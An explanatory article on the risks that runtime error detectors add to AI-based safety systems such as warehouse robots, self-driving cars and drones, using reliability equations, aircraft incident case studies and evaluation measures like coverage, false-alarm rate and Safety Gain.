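# Risks that error detectors add to AI-based safety systems

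## What an error detector does in an AI-based system

An error detector runs beside an AI component and raises an alarm when it classifies the component's output, its input or the resulting situation as unsafe. Engineers use or propose detectors for self-driving cars, warehouse robots, drones and landing aids, where people's safety depends on software that has learned its task from examples. Researchers mostly call these detectors monitors. The monitored component is called the AI function, and might be a neural network that finds pedestrians in a camera image or one that finds the runway. A detector can prevent accidents, but it also adds risk because it can miss an error, stop a machine that was working properly, or trigger a reaction more dangerous than the error.

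### One image through a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries goods along an aisle where people also walk. A camera at the front takes a picture, and a neural network searches the picture for people. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a function for autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), using one ordinary colour camera. The network draws a box around a person, and further steps estimate where the person stands and whether the person is facing the robot, 20 times a second. The function has so far run only in simulation, with one virtual worker. It is partly meant to improve efficiency, since a robot with this information need not slow down for people who have already noticed it.

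The driving software receives the boxes and keeps the robot's speed if none lies near its path. If a worker is crouching beside a half-empty pallet near the path and the network returns no box, the robot does not slow down. This is a dangerous error, meaning an error of the AI function that would lead to harm if nothing intervened. Many errors are harmless. Missing a worker two aisles away hurts nobody, and Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change a vehicle's behaviour.

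The detector in this example is a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever its beam strikes. On a robot made by MiR, the scanners cover a flat plane around it, 200 mm above the floor, according to MiR's *Obstacle detection*. Software checks whether anything has entered a "protective field" around the robot, which grows as the robot drives faster. The crouching worker's leg breaks the plane, and the detector raises an alarm. The response is what the system does next. Here the robot stops and stays still until the field has been clear for at least two seconds, according to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*. Some systems also have a backup, a simpler means of control that takes over after the alarm, such as a controller without machine learning or a human driver. A warehouse robot can usually do without a backup because it can stand still, but a car on a motorway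 is less able to do so.

AI-based systems differ in how much their safety depends on the AI function. MiR warns customers not to count the robot's 3D cameras as a safety measure in their risk assessments, and its *General safety precautions* names the laser scanners as the only safety-rated sensors. Similarly, in the tests in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a cleaning robot's camera failed to detect the thin leg of a charcoal grill, but the robot relied on its bumper for safety. These cautious arrangements are harder to keep when the job requires something a scanner cannot do, such as telling a pedestrian from a vehicle.

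### Why designers do not simply verify the AI function

For a conventional safety function, engineers can turn the goal into a rule. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not collide with a human. The rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses, and an engineer can check the software against it. Nobody can write a corresponding rule for recognizing a person in camera pixels, because the person may be crouching, wearing a winter coat or half hidden by shelving. Designers therefore train a network on examples.

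Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write down the quantity that a designer would like to know:

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · p(x)

Here x is an input, N(x) is the network's answer and f(x) is the true one. The bracketed term equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree, and p(x) is the probability that x turns up in use. The sum runs over all possible inputs, so G is the probability of a wrong answer on a random demand, a measure that safety engineers already apply to ordinary equipment. G is hard to calculate because the true answers are known only for images that somebody has collected and labelled, and p(x) depends on a warehouse whose stock, lighting and staff keep changing. No test set comes close to covering the possible images. For this reason, *Monitoring Machine Learning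 Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into daily use.

Mathematical proof gives only limited assurance about neural networks. Some methods can prove that a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, but Bensalem and colleagues report that these methods either work only on networks of limited size or allow only a limited part of the input to vary. They add that engineers of critical conventional software can aim for a program that is possibly free of faults, but that failures in neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to expect this of a network.

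A network can also give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. An image classifier usually attaches such a score to its answer, but it computes the score by rescaling its raw outputs to sum to one across the categories it has learned. The score does not measure how often such answers are right. Ferreira and colleagues cite a driving network trained without a category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every answer the network can give is wrong, but the score can still be high.

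These errors also occur outside the laboratory. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control for which public investigation reports exist. In three of them, the system did not detect a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer, and a crash attenuator (a cushion that protects cars from a fixed barrier). In the fourth, the software ignored a pedestrian because it had changed its classification of them. Bansal and colleagues caution that their list records how each system responded, which may not be what caused the crash.

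### What detectors check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts detectors for learned components by whether they examine the operating conditions, the input's similarity to the training data, or the model's own signals and outputs.

**Operating conditions** are those in which the AI function is meant to work, known in the literature as the operational design domain. In the warehouse, a detector might check that the lights are on, that the robot is inside the mapped area and that its speed is within limits. Such detectors mostly apply fixed rules to readings from additional sensors, so engineers can verify and certify them. But all these conditions can be met when a worker is crouching in a well-lit aisle, so the detector would miss an error the AI function makes there.

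**Similarity to the training data.** A network tends to do worse on inputs unlike those it learned from, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. A simple detector computes a few properties of each image, such as its brightness, colour saturation and number of edges, and raises an alarm when one of them falls outside the range that covers nearly all the training images. This works for fog or a failing camera but poorly for a strange object in a normal-looking scene. To catch such objects, engineers have tried training a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, then treating any image it rebuilds badly as probably unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is only a rough stand-in for error, because a network may cope well with an odd image and fail on an ordinary one.

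Some detectors check **the model's internal signals or outputs** for signs that the network has gone wrong on a particular input. The crudest raise an alarm when the confidence score is low. Others record the ranges of the network's internal values during correct detections and flag any detection whose values fall outside them. Some compare several networks' answers or look for inconsistency over time. For example, a person who is detected in one video frame, not in the next, and then again has probably been there throughout. Dario and colleagues tried one detector of each kind on a network that finds runways, and the three partly made up for one another's gaps.

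A simpler approach checks the physical situation with another sensor, as the warehouse scanner does, without examining the network's workings. Bansal and colleagues explain that this can be enough because, to avoid a collision, a vehicle needs to know only which ground the obstacles occupy taken together, not which obstacle occupies which part or what any of them is. Their detector uses lidar, a laser sensor with many stacked beams. It follows the beams upward from the road surface and marks an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees. If the lidar detects an obstacle that the network has not reported, and the vehicle might hit it before it could stop, the system takes corrective action.

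Because the method is geometric, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an object must be for the lidar algorithm to find it at a given distance, and from that how fast the vehicle can safely drive. They can also identify when the guarantee no longer holds. With one of their sensor set-ups, an object 75 metres away must be about 17 cm wide to guarantee that it returns a laser point. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

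A scanner that cannot tell a worker from a parked cart stops the robot for both, and Ferreira and colleagues consider a car that stops for every sensed object too conservative to be practical. Designers therefore combine methods. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, a German research project on robot arms, a camera-based AI function distinguishes people from driverless vehicles so that the arm slows or stops only for people. Conventional motion detection is added to detect people who are partly hidden or wearing protective gear that is new to the AI function.

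### The four outcomes

At any moment, the AI function may or may not be making a dangerous error, and the detector may or may not raise an alarm.

| | Dangerous error | No dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | **Correct alarm.** The network overlooks a crouching worker, the scanner registers a leg, and the robot stops. | **False alarm.** Strong sunlight produces a phantom obstacle, and the robot stops in an empty aisle. |
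| **No alarm** | **Miss.** The network overlooks a worker leaning out of a rack above the scanner's plane, and the robot drives on. | **Correct silence.** The aisle is clear and the robot keeps moving. |

The phantom obstacle is a real effect: MiR lists it among the limitations of both its scanners and its cameras.

This table is easy to fill in wrongly because its columns describe the AI function, not the accuracy of the detector's measurement. Suppose the network has found a worker ahead and the robot is already braking in good time when the scanner raises its alarm. The scanner has measured correctly, but the alarm still counts as false because there was no dangerous error to correct. Studies of unfamiliar-input detectors often use the columns "unfamiliar" and "familiar" instead, and a detector can do well on those while catching few of the dangerous errors.

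Even a correct alarm can fail to prevent an accident if it comes when the robot is too close to the worker to stop. Coverage is the share of dangerous errors that the detector both detects and helps to avert, and it can be well below the share that it detects. Many detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms.

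### When the detector is itself learned

People can inspect rules about operating conditions and laser geometry. Detectors that measure how similar an image is to the training data, or that use the model's internal signals, are mostly trained on data themselves, so the doubts about the model that led designers to add a detector also apply to these detectors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem is inherent in a large family of these detectors. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane, so it may label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence, and a detector that relies on that confidence will accept the label. They tested this idea on 14 image classifiers, with the detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. At that setting,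 detectors based on the classifiers' output scores also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

The obvious remedies helped less than expected. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" category containing cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models did better, but performance improved only slowly with size. This evidence comes from still images in research collections, and a detector for one warehouse has a narrower task, but designers probably can't rely on a learned detector to recognise everything that is new to the AI function. Ferreira and colleagues report that several published detectors performed unsatisfactorily when re-tested, despite good results in the original papers.

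Detectors of every kind can also fail in more ordinary ways. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical machines, lists incomplete coverage, stale information, incorrect thresholds, service interruptions and too many alerts. A detector can still be worth having. The crouching worker in the aisle is better off with the scanner than without it, but the same scanner will sometimes stop a loaded robot for a patch of sunlight, and the people nearby may grow less careful because they know it is there. Anyone deciding whether to add a detector has to judge whether it removes more risk than it adds.

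## Comparing the risk with the detector and without it

To find out whether a detector removes more risk than it adds, an assessor has to express both in the same unit. Safety engineers usually multiply how often something goes wrong by how much harm it does, which gives the harm per hour of operation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, did this for conventional aircraft software monitored by a second, simpler program. Part of their method does not work when the detector has learned its task from data, but their equation is still a good starting point because it separates the risk from errors that the detector misses from the risk that the detector adds.

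In a system with an operational channel and a monitor channel, the operational channel does the work, such as moving fuel between tanks, and the monitor raises an alarm if it finds a violation of a safety requirement. Other systems then ignore the operational channel's output, so the alarm turns a malfunction into a loss of function that something else has to make up for. In an AI-based system, the AI function serves as the operational channel and the detector as the monitor.

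Such a system can fail by omission (a miss) or by commission (a false alarm). Littlewood and Rushby call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures. Statisticians use the opposite numbering, as does *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), so a false alarm is a type I error. Anyone taking figures from both literatures should check which numbering each source uses.

### The equation and where its terms come from

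Littlewood and Rushby arrive at this upper limit on the risk of a system with a detector:

risk per unit time ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2|np × PB2)

The first half covers misses and the second half covers false alarms.

- c1 is the harm done by a miss, taking the worst case.
- M1 is the rate of misses due to anything the AI function and the detector share, such as a sensor.
- FA is the rate at which the AI function fails dangerously, leaving out the failures already counted in M1.
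- PB1 is the probability that the detector is imperfect with respect to misses, meaning that there is at least one dangerous failure it would not catch.
- c2 is the harm done by a false alarm, again taking the worst case.
- M2 is the rate of false alarms due to shared parts.
- FB2|np is the rate of false alarms from the detector if it is imperfect in this respect ("np" stands for "not perfect").
- PB2 is the probability that it is imperfect in this respect.

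To derive FA × PB1, take a short interval of time. A miss requires the AI function (A) to fail and the detector (B) not to notice. A detector that fails to notice is by definition imperfect, so

P(A fails and B misses it) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

By the usual rule for joint probabilities, the right-hand side equals

P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

Whether the detector has a fault is fixed by its design and does not affect whether the AI function fails in the next second, so the condition "given that B is imperfect" is unnecessary. This leaves P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect), and dividing by the length of the interval turns the first factor into a rate.

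Engineers can't normally multiply the failure probabilities of two components like this. If each of two programs fails once in a thousand demands, the two will generally fail together more often than once in a million, because some demands are hard for both. The correct formula adds a covariance term, which measures the extent to which the same demands are hard for both programs. Assessors rarely know this term and can't easily estimate it. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking whether the detector has any relevant fault, instead of how often it fails. To calculate the limit, they make the very pessimistic assumption that an imperfect detector misses every failure.

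A detector with no relevant fault never raises a false alarm, so the expected rate of false alarms is the rate for a detector with such a fault multiplied by the probability that the detector has one.

Nobody knows these quantities exactly, so assessors use their best estimates. Multiplying the estimates is valid only if revising the estimate of the AI function's failure rate would not also lead the assessor to revise the estimate for the detector. Littlewood and Rushby think this is plausible when the detector checks simple safety properties and its designers did not derive it from the same detailed requirements as the system it monitors.

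### The risk that only the detector brings

Without a detector, every dangerous failure goes uncaught, and the second half of the equation is zero because nothing else in the system can raise an alarm. The risk is therefore c1 × (M1 + FA). Adding a detector multiplies FA by PB1, which can reduce it greatly. It doesn't reduce M1, because a detector that shares a camera with the AI function can't help when that camera breaks.

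Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a PB1 of 10⁻³ is enough to reduce risk significantly, but that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a false alarm has serious consequences.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the AI function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, and shared faults are negligible. With a PB1 of 10⁻³, the rate of misses falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ an hour. Now suppose that a faulty detector would raise one false alarm an hour. If PB2 is also 10⁻³, the expected rate of false alarms is 10⁻³ an hour, so the detector adds ten times the original risk. A PB2 of 10⁻⁶ would reduce the rate of false alarms to 10⁻⁶ an hour. The same probability has such different effects because PB1 multiplies a rate that is already small, while PB2 multiplies the false-alarm rate of a faulty detector, which can be high because the detector runs all the time.

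Testing can relax the requirement on PB2. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that tests under realistic conditions could support a value of about 10⁻³ for FB2|np, and then a PB2 of about 10⁻³ might be enough. The tests must not produce a single false alarm, because one would prove the detector imperfect. Designers can also relax the requirement by making false alarms less harmful. If an alarm only sends a pilot to a checklist, c2 is small and a less strict limit on PB2 is enough.

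### Why "perfection" does not suit a learned detector

A detector is perfect, in the sense used here, if it never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. It may still breach some detailed requirement that has no bearing on safety. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the probability that a detector is perfect by imagining an urn. Each ball is a program that a comparable team might have written for the same task with the same methods, white if the program is perfect and black if it is not. Developing the detector is like drawing one ball, and the probability of imperfection is the chance of drawing a black one.

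This makes sense for a tiny checker. For example, the warehouse robot's rule compares braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. An engineer can write it in a few lines, specify exactly what it must do, and have a computer check a proof that the code does it. Such a program has a real chance of containing no relevant fault. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software analyzed this way.

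Testers routinely find errors in learned detectors, so PB1 is 1 for these detectors. The first half of the equation then becomes c1 × (M1 + FA), which equals the risk without a detector. Even a detector that catches nine dangerous errors in ten would not reduce the risk calculated in this half. PB2 is also 1, so the second half includes the full false-alarm rate. Taken literally, the equation would rule out every learned detector, but only because it makes pessimistic assumptions about imperfect detectors.

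Zhao and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so low that a failure is unlikely in the system's lifetime. Their example is a reactor protection system that has to act about twice a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, its failure probability per demand must be about one in 10,000. Learned detectors don't meet this weaker requirement either, since the ones Li and colleagues tested let through more than half of the unfamiliar images.

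One option is to keep machine learning out of the detector. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example in which a learned sensor feeds a set of guards that don't use machine learning. The guards need a higher degree of assurance than the sensor, and machine learning might make their behaviour impossible to verify. This approach works if a simple rule can do the checking, but it doesn't help a designer whose detector has to recognise people.

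### A simpler comparison for learned detectors

For a learned detector, it is better to replace the probabilities of perfection with rates that people can estimate from tests and operating records. Without the detector, the expected harm per hour is f × c1, where f is the number of dangerous errors per hour and c1 is now the average harm from one of them, instead of the worst case. With the detector, it is

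f × (1 − k) × c1 + a × c2 + s

Here k is coverage, the share of dangerous errors that the detector helps to avert. The false-alarm rate a is the number of false alarms per hour, and c2 is the average harm from each. The last term, s, is the harm per hour from the detector's other faults, such as a crash that takes the AI function's computer down with it. Subtracting one expression from the other gives the condition for adding the detector:

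f × k × c1 > a × c2 + s

The covariance still matters because it affects k. If the detector tends to fail on the same images as the AI function, it will catch fewer of the AI function's errors and k will be low. The condition therefore only works if someone measures k on the dangerous errors the AI function actually makes, because a figure from a general collection of unusual images could be far too high. The condition also assumes that f stays the same once the detector is running, which is wrong if people become less careful.

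When s is small, the condition requires the number of false alarms for each dangerous error averted to be lower than the ratio of c1 to c2. For example, if a collision does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the detector must cause fewer than 1,000 unnecessary stops for each collision it prevents. A detector also becomes harder to justify as the AI function improves, because there are fewer dangerous errors to avert, while false alarms may be as common as before.

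In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for simulated robot arms. The AI functions were vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements. During 1,562 attempts at various tasks, they repeatedly saved the state of the robot and the network so that they could restart from the same moment and see what would have happened under a different response. They also calculated the burden of stopping an attempt after an alarm, resetting the scene and trying again, measured in resets.

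In their figures for one model and one detector, about 14 of 100 attempts failed. The detector raised an alarm when the arm had gone too long without moving far, and it caught about 12 of the 14 failures. On average its alarm came at step 133 of 220, so stopping saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm threw away an attempt that would have succeeded, a loss equivalent to about 1.24 resets. Catching the 12 failures therefore saved about 1.1 resets, less than the loss from one false alarm. The detector would have saved more than it lost only if it had raised false alarms on fewer than about 1% of successful attempts, but it raised them on 7.25%.

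In the study's two main tests, the limit was only 2.0–3.3% even for an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the first step. No real detector in those tests was shown to improve on never intervening, although most scored well on the usual measures of detection quality. When the researchers weakened one of the models so that it failed more often, a detector did improve on never intervening in three of six evaluations.

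These percentages don't carry over to systems that can hurt people. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so a miss did little harm beyond the wasted time. If a miss can kill someone, c1 is far larger, and a false-alarm rate of 7% might be well worth accepting. But the study shows that a detector can score well on detection and still make things worse, and that nobody can tell whether it helps without quantifying the harm done by the response.

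### A valid warning that never reached the pilots

Littlewood and Rushby apply their analysis to two aircraft. Both had detectors whose designers faced the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, though neither aircraft used machine learning.

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 registered G-VATL was flying from Hong Kong to London with 293 passengers and 18 crew, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2005). Each of its four engines normally drew fuel from its own inner wing tank. Two fuel computers, a master and a standby, kept the inner tanks topped up from the aircraft's other tanks.

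According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007), the master computer lost the outputs that controlled the pumps and valves at 19:34 universal time, and the fuel transfers stopped. The connections that carried its warnings to the cockpit had most probably failed as well. The standby computer should have taken over, but control went to whichever computer had the better health score, and the standby's was probably lower. The inner tanks drained for almost eight hours, and no fuel warning appeared.

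At 02:58, the tank for engine 1 was down to 1,000 kg, the level at which the master computer should have triggered a low-fuel warning. A separate device, the fuel data concentrator, had a back-up signal that came on at a level between 704 and 840 kg. At the rate the tank was emptying, this signal would have warned the pilots about 20 minutes before the tank ran dry. But the flight warning computer used the back-up signal only if both fuel computers had failed, and one of them still appeared to be working.

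Engine 1 lost power at about 03:28, with around 27 tonnes of fuel still on board. When engine 4 began to run down 12 minutes later, the crew opened the valves connecting the fuel supplies and the engine recovered. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines, and nobody was hurt.

Littlewood and Rushby found no stated reason for designing the warning system to ignore a low-fuel signal, but they think the rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. A working fuel computer has data from more sensors than the back-up device and can estimate the fuel level more accurately. If they are right, the designers reduced a, the false-alarm rate, but made k worse. The back-up could not help in the situation where it mattered most, when the fuel computers had failed but the warning system still counted one of them as healthy.

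It was a poor tradeoff, because a missed low-fuel warning can lead to an engine stopping, while a false one does little harm beyond making the pilots check the gauges and work through a procedure. There was still some reason to worry about unnecessary messages on this aircraft. Barnett found that crews could expect a fuel-computer fault message on about half of their flights, usually because two processor clocks had drifted apart, and that maintenance staff largely ignored these messages.

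Another detector failed because of a programming error. Each fuel computer contained a checking processor that should have shut the computer down when an expected low-fuel warning didn't appear at its output, but the error had removed this ability from that version of the software. Barnett recommended that the back-up signal always trigger a warning, whatever the state of the fuel computers. He also asked regulators to require independent low-fuel warnings on large aircraft, as European rules already did for small aeroplanes and helicopters.

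Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred a detector that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. It could have raised an alarm hours earlier and would rarely have raised a false one. Barnett's timeline suggests that this detector would also have needed its own connection to the cockpit. The fuel computers already had a similar check, which should have produced a warning at 19:41 that fuel was not moving out of the centre tank. The master computer was probably still generating such warnings but had no way to send them.

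### A false alarm in the middle of a stall

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami, lost too much speed after levelling off at 16,000 feet. It stalled, rolled steeply to both sides and dropped more than 3,000 feet, and the pilots' main screens went blank during the upset.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, explains the cause. To catch unreliable data, the computers that drove the screens reset themselves and ran a self-test if a value such as the roll angle changed faster than a set limit. The limit for roll was 40 degrees a second. Flight 903 really was rolling faster than that, so the data were accurate and the reset was unnecessary. The first officer said that the displays disappeared "when the situation was at its gravest", and the captain said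 that they were gone for two to three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude.

The detector did not cause the stall. The NTSB (1997) attributed the accident to the crew, who had let the speed fall too far and then used the wrong recovery technique. Its probable-cause finding doesn't mention the displays. The crew regained control, but one passenger was seriously injured. The NTSB was still concerned that losing the displays could prevent pilots from recovering, and it asked for new software that would not reset during an upset.

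This case shows how easily an assessor can underestimate c2. Accurate data would exceed the roll limit only when the aircraft was moving violently, which is when the pilots most needed the screens. In level flight, a screen going blank for three seconds would be a nuisance. The harm from a false alarm must therefore be averaged over the moments when false alarms happen. Averaging over all flying hours would have made this check look almost harmless. The check also had a very low false-alarm rate, since Airbus knew of no earlier report of such a reset during an upset, but the NTSB still wanted the design changed.

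### The property checked and the event that matters

The check on Flight 903 worked as specified. Its designers wanted to detect unreliable data, but the software could only check for a related condition, a value changing faster than the limit. Littlewood and Rushby call the condition the software checks the "property" and the condition the designers care about the "event". They describe the alarm as "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because the property was present and the event was not. The screens would still have gone blank if the code had been proved free of faults and PB2 had been zero.

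For this reason, they see little point in demanding near-perfection from a detector if the property it checks is a poor sign of the event. How well a property matches an event varies from one occasion to the next, so an assessor has to measure the match as a rate. Even for a tiny, fully verified checker, the assessor therefore needs realistic estimates of k and a, both based on counts of real events. The assessor would learn nothing about the harm from counting how often the checker applied its own rule correctly.

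*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states the underlying limit formally. A guard receives observations of the world, and many different situations can produce the same observation. The guard is sound only if it rejects every observation that an unacceptable situation could produce. On Flight 903, a reading of 45 degrees a second could have come from faulty data or from an aircraft in a stall. A rule based only on this reading must treat both cases the same way. Rejecting the reading blanks the screens in a real upset, while accepting it may show the pilots false data.

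More information might solve this problem where better programming can't. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding checksums, which would reveal whether data had been corrupted in transit, or comparing the readings of several sensors. They conclude that a separate detector was probably the wrong solution for this aircraft and that its designers should have considered larger changes to the system.

The gap tends to be wider when the detector monitors an AI function. The event is then an error by a network, such as overlooking a worker. A detector that doesn't have the true answer must check something else, such as whether an image looks familiar or whether an aircraft is in the right place.

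In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, for example, one detector checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for an approach. The researchers then added artificial fog, blur and noise to the camera images but left the position data alone, so the detector could not detect the change. Even if an engineer proved that it always applied its limits correctly, it would not catch any errors caused by the altered images.

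## Measuring how many dangerous errors the detector catches

An assessor needs a value for k, the detector's coverage, to use the condition f × k × c1 > a × c2 + s. Dangerous errors are rare and hard to recognise from a single image, so most published tests count something easier, such as unfamiliar images or wrong answers of any kind.

### Why common test scores mislead

Researchers mostly test how well a detector decides whether to accept or reject each input. Ferreira and colleagues list eleven scores for this. The closest to coverage is recall, the share of bad inputs that the detector rejects, but what recall measures depends entirely on which inputs the tester has labelled as bad.

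Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, is a poor measure when errors are uncommon. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a detector on a network that finds road users in lidar data. The network missed at least one road user in about 15% of the test frames, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 85% accurate.

Many papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use a single one. The detector in *TRIM* reached an AUROC of 0.704, but at the threshold where it caught 80% of the bad frames, it also raised alarms on half of the good ones.

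Another problem is that testers may score a whole run by its highest alarm score, so an alarm just before the crash counts as much as one that left time to brake. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUROC for their robot arms using only the early part of each attempt. *EvoEye* (2026), which tests detectors for self-driving cars, counts an unsafe scenario as detected only if the detector gives a set number of consecutive warnings before the collision.

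### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that force the tester to state what counts as harm. They compare three systems on the same inputs: the AI function alone (f), the AI function with its detector (f, m), and an imaginary AI function that is always right (f*). For each input, the tester estimates a safety return S, which is higher the more safely the rest of the run goes, and a mission return M, which is higher the more of its job the system does. Then:

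Safety Gain = average of [S(f, m) − S(f)]

Residual Hazard = average of [S(f*) − S(f, m)]

Availability Cost = average of [M(f) − M(f, m)]

When the first two are added together, S(f, m) cancels out. What remains is the average of S(f*) − S(f), the hazard of the AI function alone. The detector has no influence on this total and can only move hazard from the residual part to the gain. The share of the hazard that it removes is therefore

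Safety Gain ÷ (Safety Gain + Residual Hazard).

This share equals coverage if every dangerous error is equally harmful and the detector's interventions cause no harm. If an intervention hurts somebody, the Safety Gain falls and can become negative.

In the simplest version, the tester treats every wrong answer as equally hazardous. S is 0 if the AI function is wrong and the detector raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. M is 0 if the AI function is right and the detector raises an alarm, and 1 otherwise. Each of the three measures is then a fraction of the images: those with an error and an alarm, those with an error but no alarm, and those with an alarm but no error.

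Here are ten invented images from the warehouse robot's camera.

| Image | The network's answer | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5. Empty aisles | Right | No |
| 6. Empty aisle in strong glare | Right | Yes |
| 7. Worker ahead in an unusual hood | Right: finds the worker | Yes |
| 8. Worker two aisles away | Wrong: overlooks the worker | Yes |
| 9. Worker behind a barrier | Wrong: overlooks the worker | Yes |
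| 10. Worker crouching beside the path | Wrong: overlooks the worker | No |

The network is wrong on three images. The detector catches two of these errors but misses the one in image 10, which is the only dangerous one. If the tester counts all errors, the Safety Gain is 0.2, the Residual Hazard 0.1 and the Availability Cost 0.2, so the detector seems to remove two-thirds of the hazard. If the tester counts only dangerous errors, the detector's coverage is zero. The Safety Gain is then 0, the Residual Hazard is still 0.1 and the Availability Cost rises to 0.4, because all four alarms now count as false.

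A detector's score is easier to judge against what random alarms would achieve. Four alarms on randomly chosen images would catch 40% of the three errors on average, for a Safety Gain of 0.12. In the simple version, this baseline is the share of images with an alarm multiplied by the share with an error, and readers can calculate it from the three published measures. In one test, Guerin and colleagues paired an image classifier with a detector that monitored the classifier's internal values, and altered the brightness of the test photographs. The detector had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. It therefore raised alarms on 22.8% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors, the same share that random alarms would catch on average.

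### A pedestrian and a drone

Guerin and colleagues also scored two more realistic systems, first by the errors of the network or its proposals and then by what happened to the whole system.

| Test | What counts as harm | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Any network error in a frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
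| Pedestrian | A collision | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |
| Drone | Accepting an unsafe landing site | 0.805 | 0.195 | – | 80% |
| Drone | Landing on a worse site | 0.108 | 0.212 | – | 34% |

The pedestrian test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A network locates pedestrians in the camera image, and the car brakes if the network places one inside a danger zone ahead. The detector raises an alarm if the image's contrast falls too low, as it might in fog, or if the boxes the network draws around pedestrians change implausibly from one frame to the next. Any alarm stops the car. The researchers ran this scenario 53 times, for 220 frames each, and disturbed the images in twelve ways, including smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels.

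The detector did well frame by frame, catching about three-quarters of the network's errors and raising false alarms on 6.5% of frames. Without the detector, the car hit the pedestrian in about eight of the 53 runs (15%). The detector prevented only half of these collisions, and it reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

The two results differ because one counts frames and the other counts accidents. An error in a single frame rarely hurts anyone. A collision happens when the network overlooks the pedestrian during the few frames in which the car could still have stopped, and the detector may do worse on those frames than on average. A false alarm affects every frame after it, because the car stops and never starts again. If 6.5% of frames produced false alarms at random, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, and the car would stand still for the other 205.

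Some of the simulation's rules make the detector look better than it would on a road. The simulated car stops from one frame to the next, while a real one would need time to brake. Only collisions with the pedestrian count as harm, so the results would not include rear-end crashes caused by needless stops. However, the Availability Cost is probably too high, since a real car could drive on after a false alarm. Four collisions out of eight are also too few for a precise estimate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the choice of harm matters than of how such a detector would perform in traffic.

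In the drone test, a drone over a city has lost track of its position and must land at once. A network labels each pixel of a camera image as building, road, car, tree, low vegetation, person or background. The software then proposes circular landing sites free of dangerous categories such as roads and buildings, and picks the one with the lowest hazard score. The detector re-examines each proposed site at higher resolution and rejects it if it finds a dangerous pixel. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 70 aerial photographs and five disturbed versions of each, 420 images in all. It did not include an Availability Cost, because an emergency landing has no purpose except safety.

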